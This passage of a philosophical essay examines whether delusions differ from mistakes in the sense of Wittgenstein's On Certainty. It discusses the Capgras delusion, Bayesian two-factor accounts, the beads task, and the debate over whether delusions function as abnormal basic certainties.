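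This convincingly answers anyone who thinks that the judge's attitude creates the difference between mistake and delusion. It explains how the housing officer can be wrong about his tenant, and how Drury could have been wrong about Wittgenstein. It answers the question of standards less completely, because someone has to say what counts as a good reason. The king can dismiss Moore's fossil and still respond to everything he has learned to regard as evidence.

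Judging people by their own standards works in some cases. If a Zande man accepted the oracle's verdict on everything except his wife's fidelity, and rejected it on that however many fowls he used, he would be going wrong by a test he himself relied on. But this approach doesn't work for a man who takes the colours of passing cars as messages and scrupulously revises his beliefs with every car. He responds to what he takes to be evidence, and *Is there a Problem of Demarcation for Hinges?* rightly observes that even a deluded person may cite some. The paper concludes that we can't say what is wrong in such cases without judging how well a person's basic certainties put him in touch with reality. §74 already requires such a judgement, because it refers to what the mistaken person *rightly* knows, and whoever applies it has to rely on his own view of what is right.

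Responsiveness to reasons also comes in degrees. Plenty of people cling to a political opinion or a grudge long after their reasons have gone, and no fact about them fixes the point at which stubbornness becomes delusion. People differ in how responsive they are, but those who judge a belief choose how unresponsive its holder must be before they stop treating it as a mistake. They may reasonably set different thresholds for deciding whether to lend someone money and whether to keep her in hospital.

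Finally, it is hard to find out how someone would respond to reasons unless a person he has cause to trust gives him some. A patient who rejects a doctor's assurance that nobody is following him may be unresponsive to evidence, or he may sensibly give little weight to the word of a stranger who has just locked the door. If his brother, whom he does trust, walks the route with him and shows him that the man he suspects lives along it, the doctor will learn much more from his reply.

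## Do people with delusions have grounds for them?

A doctor who watches a patient answer a brother he trusts may learn whether evidence can still change the patient's mind, but not whether he had grounds for his belief when he formed it. Some psychiatrists have thought that people with certain delusions have no grounds for them, and that illness alone makes them believe. Others think that these people reason much as everyone else does, but from very unusual experiences.

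### Jaspers and Maher

In *General Psychopathology* (1913), Karl Jaspers distinguished understanding a state of mind, which means seeing how it grew out of another state of mind, from explaining it, which means finding its cause. We can understand why a man becomes suspicious after his business partner cheats him without studying other cases like his. But a doctor has to see many cases before she can explain a certain kind of confusion as the effect of a brain disease.

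Jaspers thought that doctors can explain the delusions he called primary but cannot understand them. *Delusions and Empiricism*, by Bongiorno and Parrott, quotes him as writing that the experiences behind them remain "largely incomprehensible, unreal and beyond our understanding". He thought we can understand other delusions. For example, if a severely depressed man wrongly believes that he has lost all his money, we can see how his bleak mood might lead him to believe something so bleak.

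This is close to §74. Jaspers separates explaining from understanding much as Wittgenstein separates causes from reasons, and his primary delusions resemble the belief of the friend at §71, which has a cause but no ground. But the two distinctions classify the depressed man's delusion differently. Jaspers would call it understandable, because the man's mood helps us to understand it. The man doesn't take his mood to be evidence about his bank balance, though, so it isn't a ground, and the grounds test would put his delusion with the friend's belief.

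Bortolotti and Broome explain in *Delusional Beliefs and Reason Giving* that psychiatrists who follow Jaspers also separate the content of a delusion from its form. The content is the theme, such as persecution or love, which often reflects the patient's life and culture. The form includes how the belief relates to the reasons the patient can give for it. We may therefore understand why an accountant's delusion is about tax inspectors without understanding why he has a delusion at all.

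The psychologist Brendan Maher thought that deluded people do have grounds. He wrote in 1974 that a delusion is "a hypothesis designed to explain unusual perceptual phenomena", a description that Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton quote with approval in *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (2010). Some of his patients had first noticed a crackling sound that kept coming from a wall, or light from a window that seemed far too bright. On Maher's view, the illness affects what patients experience, but they reason normally about it, looking for an explanation as a scientist does for a surprising result.

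A man who hears crackling may come to believe that someone has hidden a microphone in his wall. If Maher is right, this belief has a ground in something the man knows, because he really does hear crackling. By the grounds test, he has made a mistake. A listener may find the belief incomprehensible only because she has never heard the sound. McKay makes a related point in *Delusional Inference* against the older psychiatric definition of a delusion as resting on incorrect inference. A good inference can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from something false.

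Most people who hear crackling in a wall suspect the wiring, so Maher has to say why an odd experience leads to such an extraordinary explanation, and whether anyone with the same experience would have reached it. Psychologists have studied these questions most closely in one rare delusion.

### Faces in the Capgras delusion

A person with the Capgras delusion believes that a double or an impostor has replaced someone close, usually a husband, wife, parent or child. The delusion is named after Joseph Capgras, who with Jean Reboul-Lachaux described a "Mme M." in 1923. She believed that doubles had replaced her family and neighbours, and that other doubles had then replaced those, eighty times in her husband's case. The delusion can occur in schizophrenia, in dementia or after a head injury.

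In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that patients with the Capgras delusion recognise a familiar face but lack the emotional response that normally comes with recognising it. They compared the delusion with prosopagnosia, a condition in which people cannot recognise faces they used to know. Some people with prosopagnosia still sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face than when they see a stranger's, although they can't say whose face it is. Researchers detect this by passing a tiny current between two fingers, because sweat makes the skin conduct better. Ellis and Young predicted the opposite for Capgras patients, who would know whose face it was but respond as if it were a stranger's.

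Ellis and Lewis (2001) review the first test of this prediction, which compared five psychiatric patients with the delusion, five psychiatric patients without it and five healthy people. The two comparison groups showed stronger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. The Capgras patients responded to a loud tone as much as the healthy people did, so their skin had not simply stopped responding.

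*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. When he saw his parents, he took his father, and less firmly his mother, for an impostor, but he accepted both on the telephone. In three sessions over six weeks, his responses to familiar faces were never significantly larger than his responses to unfamiliar ones, whereas five of six students showed a significant difference. The sessions were small, however. In the first, DS saw only seven familiar and eight unfamiliar faces. His average response to the familiar ones was four times as large, though his responses varied too much for the difference to be significant. In the third, his average response to the unfamiliar faces was larger.

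Most later studies of the delusion also describe single patients. *Far from the heart far from the eye* (Brighetti, Bonifacci and colleagues, 2007) describes a patient with no brain lesions. *Catching the imposter in the brain* (Nuara, D'Orio and Avanzini, 2020) describes a man who believed that an impostor had replaced his son but had no such belief about his daughter. His body responded more strongly to his daughter's face than to his son's, but similarly to their voices. He, too, had the delusion only when looking at his son.

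The first study gives some evidence that the delusion does not cause the weak response, even though a man who is sure that he is looking at a stranger might well respond as he would to a stranger. Ameller, Picard and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces in Schizophrenia*, note that the familiar faces in that study belonged to famous people, and the Capgras delusion is normally about people close to the patient. If the patients responded weakly even to celebrities whom they did not take for impostors, the belief can hardly have weakened the response.

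Ameller and colleagues ran a larger study using faces of people each participant saw several days a week. They tested 32 people with schizophrenia, 16 of whom had disorders of familiarity, and 16 healthy people. Only the group with disorders of familiarity failed to respond more strongly to the familiar faces. But that group included eight people to whom familiar people seemed strange, five to whom strangers seemed familiar, and three who had both experiences. The study did not compare these subgroups, so it cannot show that a weak response to familiar faces leads to a belief in impostors in particular.

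### Why one abnormality is not enough

Some people lack the normal response to familiar faces but have no delusion. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, tested four patients with damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes. All four recognised familiar faces normally, yet their skin did not respond more to those faces than to unfamiliar ones. If Maher were right that the abnormal experience is enough to produce the delusion, these patients should have taken their families for impostors.

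The evidence that they did not is weaker than one might expect. Coltheart and colleagues say that the patients correctly identified their husbands, wives and other relatives, but their source is a personal communication from Daniel Tranel in 2008, thirteen years after the study appeared. Other delusions provide further evidence that people can have the supposed initial abnormality without the delusion. A few people with a paralysed left arm say that the arm belongs to someone else, but many others with the same paralysis know it is theirs. Some people have a disease that stops their autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, from responding to anything. They don't conclude that they are dead, as people with the Cotard delusion do. Coltheart and colleagues list seven delusions for which they can find such cases, although for two of the seven the abnormality is still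 a hypothesis.

Cases like these led to *two-factor theories*. The first factor is an abnormality that prompts an idea, such as that this woman is not my wife. It differs between delusions and explains what each is about. The second factor is a fault in evaluating ideas, and explains why the patient believes the idea instead of dismissing it. Hirstein and Ramachandran had proposed something similar for DS, with one injury affecting his emotional response to faces and another affecting a mechanism that checks beliefs for consistency. The theory still has defenders. *What is Capgras delusion* restates it for several forms of the delusion, and *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* describes a study of stroke patients whose injuries were connected both to brain regions involved in familiarity and to parts of the right frontal lobe that respond when an expectation fails.

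The theory leaves open what the second fault is. If it affects how a patient weighs evidence, he may have grounds for his delusion but reason badly from them. If it lets an idea become a belief without his weighing any evidence, he may have no grounds.

### How likely is an impostor?

Coltheart and colleagues tried to identify exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. They imagine a man whose stroke has disconnected his ability to recognise faces from his emotional response to them. He sees his wife in the kitchen and recognises her features, but does not have his usual emotional response. They compare two hypotheses, that she is his wife and that she is a stranger who looks like his wife.

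They use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising one's confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. For two competing hypotheses, it says:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Before he sees her, the man gives the stranger hypothesis a probability of 1/100 and the wife hypothesis 99/100. The odds of a stranger are therefore 1 to 99.
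2. If she is a stranger, a missing response is almost certain, and they put its probability at 999/1000. If she is his wife, it is very surprising, and they put its probability at 1/1000. The likelihood ratio is 999.
3. Multiplying 1/99 by 999 gives about 10. The stranger hypothesis is now about ten times as probable as the wife hypothesis, which makes its probability about 91 per cent.

Coltheart and colleagues conclude that the man has not yet done anything irrational. An improbable hypothesis has become probable because it explains the evidence so much better than its rival, as can happen in good scientific reasoning. Their argument adds numerical probabilities to Maher's view.

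McKay objects that the first number, 1/100, is too high. A man who sees his wife once a day and gives the stranger hypothesis that probability each time would expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay instead tries a probability of 0.00027, or about one impostor in ten years, which is still a very high estimate. With the likelihoods unchanged, the odds of the stranger hypothesis after the evidence are about 0.27 to 1, a probability of 21 per cent, so a rational man would go on believing that the woman is his wife.

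With these likelihoods, the stranger hypothesis ends up more probable only if its initial probability is above 1/1000. Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the missing response is stronger evidence than they had assumed, but with an initial probability of 0.00027, the likelihood ratio would have to be more than about 3,700. It would have to be far higher if a sensible husband thinks impostors are rarer than that.

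McKay suggests that the second factor is a bias towards whatever hypothesis best explains the evidence, however improbable that hypothesis was to begin with. In his model, the bias pulls the initial probabilities of the two hypotheses towards being equal. A pull of only 2 per cent is enough to bring the delusion back:

| Initial probability of a stranger | Bias | Probability of a stranger after the evidence |
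|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 91% |
| 0.00027 | none | 21% |
| 0.00027 | 2% pull towards equal probabilities | 91% |

The first and last rows agree because the bias raises 0.00027 to about 0.01, the figure Coltheart and colleagues started with. They treat that figure as something a healthy man might think, while McKay treats it as a symptom. McKay's description seems better, since hardly any husband expects three impostors a year.

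The choice of hypotheses raises a further problem. Hirstein and Ramachandran ask why a patient doesn't simply think that this is his father but that he no longer feels the warmth. If the man in the kitchen believes a doctor who tells him about his stroke, he should expect the response to be missing whether or not the woman is his wife. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1, and the odds return to 1 to 99 even on the figures Coltheart and colleagues chose. So a rational patient could escape the delusion without any new evidence about his wife, provided he could believe that the stroke had affected his own responses.

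### Can a missing response be a ground?

The calculation compares a belief with some evidence, but it does not show that the man has that evidence. Coltheart and colleagues say that he does not notice the missing response, because people are not aware of what their autonomic nervous systems are doing. On their account, his brain unconsciously registers the failure, looks for a hypothesis that would explain it and settles on one. The first relevant thing he is aware of is the belief that this woman is not his wife.

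In that case the missing response is not a ground, since he can't take something to support his belief if he is unaware of it. If someone asked him why he thought the woman was a stranger, he could not mention his skin. He could learn about it only from a laboratory, and then only as a hypothesis about what caused his belief. The process in his brain may follow Bayes' theorem perfectly, but the husband himself has done no reasoning that anyone could fault.

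Young's *Amending the revisionist model* contrasts this account with the traditional one, in which the damage first produces an odd conscious experience and the belief follows. Bongiorno and Parrott also think it plausible that an abnormal bodily response would produce some conscious feeling, perhaps a vague sense that something is wrong with the familiar face. A man with that feeling could at least say "She seems different", which sounds much more like a ground.

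Even then, the feeling could lead to the belief in several ways. Some theorists think the man adopts the belief to explain the feeling. Others think his experience already presents the woman as an impostor, and he accepts it at face value, as people usually accept what they see. In both cases he treats his experience as a reason. Bongiorno and Parrott point out that it need not be a *good* reason. They imagine people who see many Fs that are all G and infer that most Fs are not G. Such a person, after seeing ten white swans, would conclude that most swans are not white. That is a terrible inference, but the ten swans are still her ground for it.

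The feeling may also cause the belief without being a reason for it. The man may associate a certain feeling with the idea of an impostor, so that the feeling brings the idea to mind. Or he may automatically believe whatever his experience presents before he can assess it. Marta's flight time influenced her belief about the train in roughly this way, and she had no ground for that belief.

The skin studies cannot show whether a patient reasons from a strange feeling or the feeling merely triggers his belief, because the readings could be exactly the same in both cases. The studies provide good, if limited, evidence about what prompts the Capgras delusion, but finding out whether a patient has a ground for it also requires asking him.

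### What patients say when asked

Bortolotti and Broome compare several textbook cases. A young man is suddenly convinced that the lead singer in certain songs on the radio has his voice, and he can't say why. Another man says that his wife is unfaithful because the fifth lamp-post on the left is unlit. A woman believes that someone draws her blood with a needle while she sleeps, because she has spots on her arms. A fourth patient says that the man who drives the family car and pays the bills looks very much like her husband but is a little fatter.

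The young man offers no ground, and his belief is as close as any of these to what Jaspers called primary. The wife clearly does offer one, which is that her husband is too fat. This is a sensible *sort* of ground, since a difference in build can show that two people are not the same, although the same person can also gain weight.

The lamp-post is harder to classify. Bortolotti and Broome think that the man has not really given a reason unless he can say something about how the lamp-post relates to his wife. He might add that the government is leaving signs that only he can read. This would be wildly implausible, but a listener could then see what he took the lamp-post to show. If he can add nothing, he still says "because", and he may take the lamp-post to support his belief. On a lenient understanding of grounds, he then has one. If the lamp really is out, he also knows that ground to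 be true, but it doesn't make his belief fit with what he knows, because nothing else he knows connects street lighting with fidelity.

The woman with the spots shows that a patient can have a ground for her belief even though the belief depends little on it. Her interviewer told her that the spots were freckles and showed her his own. She agreed that they were similar, but still believed that someone was taking her blood. If the spots had been the basis of her belief, her confidence should have dropped at least a little. She may have had the belief first and then found the spots when she looked for a way to defend it.

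DS's answers were less informative still. When the experimenter asked why he thought his father was an impostor, he said, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," which only repeats the belief. The experimenter then asked why anyone would pretend to be his father. DS found that surprising too, and suggested that his real father might have paid the man to look after him. This answer is thoughtful, but it explains the impostor's behaviour and gives no ground for thinking there is an impostor.

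Bortolotti and Broome conclude that people with delusions differ greatly in how far they can support their delusions with reasons. Their cases are not a representative sample, so we cannot tell from them how many patients are like the young man and how many are like the wife. Bortolotti and Broome call for proper studies of how patients defend their beliefs. But a few cases are enough to show that some people with delusions offer grounds and some do not, so offering a ground cannot be what separates a mistake from a delusion.

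### Beads from a jar

Psychologists have also tested whether people with delusions need less evidence than others before they decide what to believe. In a 1988 experiment, which McKay describes, Huq, Garety and Hemsley used two hidden jars. One held 85 red beads and 15 yellow ones, and the other held 85 yellow and 15 red. The experimenter drew beads that supposedly came at random from one of the jars, and participants could ask for up to twenty before saying which jar it was. People with delusions asked for fewer beads than the comparison participants, and nearly half of those with delusions decided after a single bead.

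Deciding after one bead isn't obviously a mistake, though this "jumping to conclusions" seems to fit McKay's account. If both jars are equally likely at the start, a red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent likely. A second red bead raises this to about 97 per cent. Someone who stops after one bead has chosen the more probable answer, and may not think a little more certainty is worth the wait. McKay notes that participants usually have no financial reason to go on.

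He suggests a better test, in which one jar is more likely from the start. Suppose the experimenter says that she uses the mostly yellow jar nine times out of ten, and then draws a red bead. The probability that the bead came from the mostly red jar is only about 39 per cent. Anyone who confidently names that jar has given the bead too much weight relative to what they knew beforehand, which is the fault McKay attributes to the Capgras patient.

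Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that haste makes a belief a delusion. More than half of the deluded participants in the 1988 experiment asked for more than one bead, and plenty of people without delusions decide too quickly. According to *A cognitive account of belief*, haste may be one of several influences on persecutory delusions. On this account, anxiety and an existing view of the world as hostile bring threatening explanations to mind, and haste could then lead people to accept one they would otherwise have found implausible. A person who jumps to a conclusion in this way has some grounds for it but has not waited for enough.

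Other research suggests that deluded people may treat the wrong things as evidence. In a 2007 brain-imaging study by Corlett, Murray and colleagues, which McKay also describes, participants learned which foods caused allergic reactions and then saw some cases that broke the pattern. In healthy people, part of the right frontal lobe responded more to the surprising cases than to the expected ones. In patients with delusions, it responded about equally to both, and the difference was smaller in patients with more severe delusions. If ordinary events keep seeming surprising, a person will keep looking for explanations of things that need none. He may then have plenty of grounds, such as a look from a passer-by or a car parked across the road, but the brain response that makes them seem important gives him no reason to think they are.

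### Forming a belief and keeping it

The bead experiment measures how much evidence people want before they form a belief. The skin studies also mainly address how a belief forms, although the researchers tested patients who already had the delusion, in DS's case for about two years. Neither shows why someone keeps a belief despite what relatives and doctors say and despite physical evidence such as a wedding ring.

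Coltheart and colleagues put the fault at this second stage. The man in the kitchen soon learns that his friends recognise the woman, that her ring has his wife's initials inside it, and that she remembers things only his wife could know. In one illustration they give such evidence a probability of 1/100 if she is a stranger and 90/100 if she is his wife. If he starts with odds of ten to one that she is a stranger, the evidence should reduce them to about one to nine, making him 90 per cent sure that she is his wife. They think that Capgras patients don't revise their belief in this way because they reject or ignore the new evidence. The patients with frontal damage do revise theirs, and so soon give up their false belief.

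The patient would then have a ground for the delusion at first, if the unconscious evidence counts as one, but would keep believing it for no good reason. Coltheart and colleagues admit, though, that nobody has shown the frontal patients ever took their relatives for strangers. To find out, researchers would have to ask such patients about their husbands and wives straight after the injury.

McKay raises two more objections. If the second fault stops people from responding to new evidence, it must start after the first, or the man would not have responded to the missing feeling either. It would have to start in the short time between his forming the belief and his friends' correcting it. And a man who couldn't respond to new evidence would be unable to learn that the weather had changed or that the government had fallen, but Capgras patients can generally learn such things. On McKay's account,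 the same bias is present from the start, so the belief is badly founded when the patient forms it, and the timing of the two faults doesn't matter.

Coltheart and colleagues answer the second objection by saying that the system for revising beliefs is weak in these patients, but not destroyed. It can deal with passing odd thoughts, but not with a response that is missing every time the patient sees his wife. They cite a woman, AR, whose left arm was paralysed after a stroke and who believed that it was her mother's. When doctors ran ice water into her left ear as part of a routine test, she acknowledged that the arm was hers. Two hours later the delusion had returned.

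Nobody had given AR a new argument, and the cold water was no evidence about whose arm it was. So her belief seems to have been sustained by a cause and not a ground. However, cold water in the left ear also activates parts of the right side of the brain, including the frontal lobe, and may have helped her use evidence she already had. In the same way, a cup of coffee can help a tired shopkeeper find the missing one in his sum without giving him a new reason.

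DS's father tried to change his son's mind by walking into the room and announcing that the impostor had gone to China and that he was the real father. For a time DS accepted this, and told the experimenters that the man who had brought him was his father. A week later he said that the impostor had returned. So DS could respond to what people told him about his father, at least when it allowed him to go on believing that there had been an impostor. A patient like this still does some reasoning about the subject of his delusion.

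We cannot infer from these single cases how strongly people with delusions in general discount contrary evidence. But the cases do suggest that having a ground for *forming* a belief is a poor guide to whether someone has made a mistake. The Marta who accuses the railway formed her belief on a better ground than most Capgras patients have, yet people doubt that she is merely mistaken because of her later reply to the clerk.

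### A difference of degree?

Lisa Bortolotti has long argued that delusions are continuous with ordinary irrational beliefs. With Broome, she points out that most people make systematic errors about probability, hold conflicting attitudes and fail to act on what they say they believe. A person with a delusion may form a belief on too little evidence, cling to it despite contrary evidence and fail to connect it with her other beliefs. Healthy people do all of this too, though usually less dramatically. Bortolotti and Broome therefore doubt that any single feature separates delusions from other irrational beliefs.

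McKay's model gives this view some unexpected support. Its bias can take any value, and with his figures a pull of about 0.15 per cent towards equal probabilities is enough to make the stranger hypothesis the more probable one. Two men with the same injury might therefore differ only very slightly in how they weigh evidence, yet only one would recognise his wife. The exact figure means little, since it depends on probabilities that McKay and others chose for illustration. But the model shows that a small difference in how people reason can lead to a large difference in what they believe.

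Some philosophers and psychiatrists reply that delusions are not really beliefs. They would expect a man who truly believed that a stranger had taken his wife's place to be frightened and to go looking for her, yet DS called his supposed impostor a nice guy. Bortolotti and Broome answer that many ordinary beliefs have little effect on what people do, and that schizophrenia can weaken emotion and motivation, so a patient may not act on what he believes. Other patients do act, and Ellis and Lewis mention people with the Capgras delusion who were prepared to kill the "impostor". The objection may be right about some patients, but it doesn't hold for delusions in general.

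A better objection is that delusions and ordinary prejudices have different kinds of cause. At least some delusions seem to involve a malfunction that ordinary prejudice does not, such as the loss of the response most people have to their mother's face. Cold water in the ear can also relieve a delusion for two hours, but it is unlikely to change a stubborn voter's political opinions. If Campbell is right that deluded people treat their delusions as basic certainties, the difference is again one of kind, because it lies in the role the belief plays and not in how badly the person reasons.

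Bortolotti can accept that the causes differ, because her thesis is about the ways in which beliefs are irrational. Prosopagnosia is also a malfunction, and a woman who has it may greet the wrong man at a party and apologise when he speaks. The malfunction explains her error, but she had a ground for her belief, perhaps his height and coat, and simply made a mistake. A malfunction can give someone misleading evidence, weaken her ability to weigh evidence, or produce a belief without any evidence. She clearly has no ground only in the last case, and the young man who hears his own voice on the radio may be an example.

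## Are delusions beliefs held as basic certainties?

The clinical psychologist John Rhodes was once talking to a patient called Bryan, who was making slow movements like those of tai chi. The sun was going down outside the window, and Bryan said he was "setting the sun". He seemed fully convinced that his movements were making it set. Rhodes and Richard Gipps published the story in 2008, and Jakob Ohlhorst opens *The Certainties of Delusion* (2021) with it.

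Bryan gave no grounds for his remark, but everyone's basic certainties lack grounds too, so that can't be what makes his belief disordered. Basic certainties also resist evidence, as his belief does. If the sun went behind a cloud every time a woman raised her hand, she would suspect a coincidence or a trick and remain sure that her arms don't move the sun. Some philosophers explain the resemblance by saying that a delusion is an abnormal basic certainty.

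### Campbell's proposal

John Campbell made this proposal in "Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion" (2001). He starts from Davidson's view that we can ascribe beliefs to a person only if we take her to be broadly rational. If a woman says that she is dead, either she has no beliefs we could describe, or her words can be interpreted in a way that makes her rational.

Campbell doesn't think that a strange experience of the kind Maher described would make it rational for a patient to believe she is dead. According to Ohlhorst's later handbook chapter, *Rationalism*, Campbell points out that nobody can have evidence of her own death, because the dead have no evidence. A sensible person with an unsettling experience would conclude that she was ill. Campbell also has an argument about meaning, which Bellaar (2016) sets out in *Understanding Schizophrenia*. To understand the sentence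 "This woman is not my wife", a man has to know how to check it, for instance by asking her about things that only the two of them remember. If a Capgras patient held this as a hypothesis, he would check it, but he doesn't even begin to. Campbell would rather say that the patient means something different by his words than that he understands them normally and is wildly irrational.

Campbell therefore suggests that a delusion has the same status for the patient as basic certainties, or "framework propositions", have for everyone else. The patient doesn't check it because he relies on it when he checks other things. Ariso (2019), in *Delusion Formation through Uncertainty and Possibility-blindness*, quotes the case of JK, a patient who said that she was dead. Her interviewers asked whether she could feel her heart beating, or heat and cold, or a full bladder. She replied that she had these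 feelings even though she was dead, so they were clearly no evidence that she was alive. Her reasoning is good if we grant that she is dead.

Campbell also thinks that an organic malfunction first produces the belief, which then changes the patient's experience, so that a man feels nothing on seeing his wife *because* he takes her for an impostor. He thinks the patient's words change meaning too, so that when JK calls herself "dead", it no longer follows that she has stopped breathing. Campbell compares this to a scientific revolution as Thomas Kuhn described it, in which the two sides use the same words but can't fully understand each other.

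If Campbell is right, Bryan's belief is one of the starting points of his inferences, so it does not result from a bad inference. Nothing would count for him as finding out that it was wrong, so by the argument from §54 and related remarks, it could not be a mistake.

Naomi Eilan developed the proposal at about the same time. She wanted to explain how delusions can be partly understandable and also utterly strange. A listener can follow a deluded man's reasoning for a while by treating his delusion as beyond question. If he is certain that the IRA is out to get him, the listener can see why he won't open a parcel. But the listener is only supposing this and can't adjust all her own certainties to match, so his next conclusion may take her completely by surprise. Eilan also suggests that emotion turns an odd belief into a certainty. A jealous husband begins with a suspicion that he could test,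 and his jealousy puts it beyond testing. On this view, the restaurant bill looks like proof to him only because he is already certain of the affair.

### Bayne and Pacherie's objections

In a 2004 reply to Campbell, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie separated his claim about what causes a delusion from his claim about the role it plays among the patient's other beliefs, since either could be true without the other.

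Campbell's claim about causes is weak. If a malfunction simply implants a belief, the patient is even harder to understand than if he had a strange experience, which he could at least cite in support of the belief. Bayne and Pacherie also ask why, if brain damage can implant beliefs, delusions don't cover as many topics as beliefs do. Strokes don't seem to convince people that Peru borders Norway, for example. And it is hard to see how a belief about one's wife could weaken an automatic skin response. The first skin study of Capgras patients supports Bayne and Pacherie on this point, since it found weak responses to celebrities. Ohlhorst defends the rest of Campbell's theory but gives up this part as a general account. He thinks that drugs, depression and brain injuries probably produce delusions in different ways.

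Bayne and Pacherie accept that delusions resist evidence much as basic certainties do. But they point out that patients often know how strange their delusions are, and many admit that they would find a similar story absurd if someone else told it. Delusions also tend to stay isolated from the patient's other beliefs, whereas a basic certainty affects nearly everything a person thinks and does. Bayne and Pacherie also doubt that the patients' words have changed their meaning, and ask what a Capgras patient believes, if not that an impostor has replaced his wife. In *Doxasticism and Delusion*, Noordhof agrees with them about patients with a single delusion, because these patients appreciate how other people use the words and seem to understand them normally when talking about anything else.

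Ohlhorst replies that a deluded person's certainty may be very narrow. JK is certain only that *she* is dead although she breathes and talks. She can go on assuming that other dead people lie still, and can call another woman's claim to be dead absurd. The meaning of "dead" then changes only when she applies it to herself. Wittgenstein's certainty that his name was L. W. (§486) also concerned only one person. This is a good answer to the objections about isolation and meaning, but it doesn't explain why patients find their own delusions hard to believe, when Wittgenstein had no such difficulty with his belief about his name.

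### Double bookkeeping

Some patients keep a delusion apart from their other beliefs and also fail to act on it, which is called *double bookkeeping*. Thornton (2008), in *Why the idea of framework propositions cannot contribute to an understanding of delusions*, quotes the psychologist Louis Sass on patients who say that the doctors and nurses are trying to poison them and then happily eat the food they bring. Thornton also describes a woman who thought that fire-breathing animals had appeared in her laboratory. She didn't call security or the fire brigade, and she couldn't explain afterwards why she hadn't.

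This is especially awkward for Campbell, because people show their basic certainties mainly in what they do. At §148 Wittgenstein asks why he doesn't check that he has two feet before getting up from a chair, and answers that there is no why and this is simply how he acts. By that standard, a patient who eats her supper is certain that the food is safe, and what she tells the nurse contradicts this certainty without replacing it. Likewise, if Bryan had stopped halfway through his exercises and switched on a lamp because it would soon be dark, he would have been relying on the sun to go down without him.

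Bellaar thinks that double bookkeeping puzzles us only because we take the patient to be describing the world. He suggests that her words may instead express an experience of meaning. Wittgenstein, for example, was inclined to call Wednesday fat and Tuesday lean, but he did not expect Wednesday to weigh more. This is an attractive way to understand Bryan, because a man whose arms sink with the sun might well feel that he and the sun were making one movement, and "setting the sun" would be a natural way to express that feeling.

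But Rhodes thought that Bryan believed it, and other patients act on what they say. Ohlhorst mentions the logician Kurt Gödel, who was so afraid of poison that he starved. So Bellaar's suggestion can't cover all delusions. Where it applies, the patient has no false belief, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is mistaken.

### Can a false certainty make sense?

Thornton has a more fundamental objection to Campbell, which is that we can't understand the idea of an abnormal basic certainty. Basic certainties help to fix what our words mean, so someone who denies one in ordinary circumstances fails to describe anything, even falsely. A delusion that worked as a basic certainty and that we would call false would have to be a sort of "nonsensical sense", which Thornton thinks is incoherent.

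Thornton borrows an example from the *Philosophical Investigations*. "Milk me sugar" consists of English words but has no meaning in English. We could give it one, perhaps "Bring me sugar", but then the request would no longer be strange. In the same way, if we found a meaning for "dead" that made JK's statement true, we would have explained her delusion away. Thornton adds that we can't identify someone's basic certainties from outside, by finding out which of her thoughts stay fixed while others change. We have to see what she treats as a reason for what, and to do that we must already understand her.

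When Bryan says "I am setting the sun", we understand him to mean that he is making it go down. His wording is a little like "Milk me sugar", because in English nobody sets the sun, but his meaning is clear. Frazer describes people who tried to hasten or delay the sunset, and his readers understand what they were trying to do. We also understand the king of §92, who is certain, falsely, that the world began with him. So a false belief can play the role of a basic certainty and still make sense.

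Thornton could reply that the king's court shares his certainty, while nobody shares Bryan's. Rules of language need a community, and if basic certainties are like rules of language, perhaps they need one too. Bellaar supports this with Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If nobody but Bryan follows a rule, nothing distinguishes his following it from his merely thinking he does.

Ohlhorst answers that this confuses language with knowledge. A language must be shared to work, but one person can organise her beliefs around a conviction that nobody else has, just as a very clever player could play chess against herself in her head. He also says that we can reason from certainties we don't hold, as mathematicians do when they study curved space. The comparison with mathematics is less helpful, because mathematicians state their assumptions exactly, and nobody has stated axioms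 under which a dead person could talk. But Ohlhorst seems right about Bryan, who doesn't need a new language to think that his arms move the sun.

Gipps had earlier been sympathetic to Campbell's idea, but in *contra bardina* (2018) he calls it "utterly wrong". He argues that basic certainties are paradigms of sense and delusions paradigms of nonsense, and that a deluded person only seems to himself to mean something. In *hinges, again*, he takes part of this back, accepting that a deluded person reasons *from* his delusion and not about it, as sane people do with their certainties, and that this helps to explain why nobody can talk him out of it. But he still thinks the two kinds of certainty have different sources. A sane person is certain because the world guides her thinking, while in delusion the person's own thought tries to take the world's place.

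Gipps also observes that patients readily state their delusions, as Bryan did unprompted, whereas people hardly ever put basic certainties into words outside philosophy classes. If a woman remarked at dusk that she was *not* setting the sun, her friends would probably worry about her.

### A certainty that has gone missing

In the paper that contains Bryan's story, Rhodes and Gipps suggest that a deluded person has lost a normal certainty. They say a psychiatrist can tell almost at once that someone like Bryan is deluded, without finding out how many people think they can set the sun, because his remark conflicts with something everyone takes for granted. In their view, Bryan can be so sure of his belief because the ordinary certainty about arms and the sun, which would normally prevent such a belief from forming, no longer does so in him.

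On this view, Bryan has lost a bedrock of dispositions rather than a proposition he used to accept. Gipps (2009), in *neither top down nor bottom up*, says this bedrock normally keeps a person in step with others without any thought. Stanghellini, in *Schizophrenic Delusions, Embodiment, and the Background*, notes that Rhodes and Gipps do not regard the basic disturbance as a deficiency in reasoning. In a 2011 paper, which Bellaar quotes, they apply the idea to the Capgras delusion. The patient means just what he says, that this woman is not his wife, but his statement strains the certainties that allow us to understand it. According to Rhodes and Gipps, this strain makes the belief a delusion and not "merely a mistake", which is very close to what Wittgenstein says at §71.

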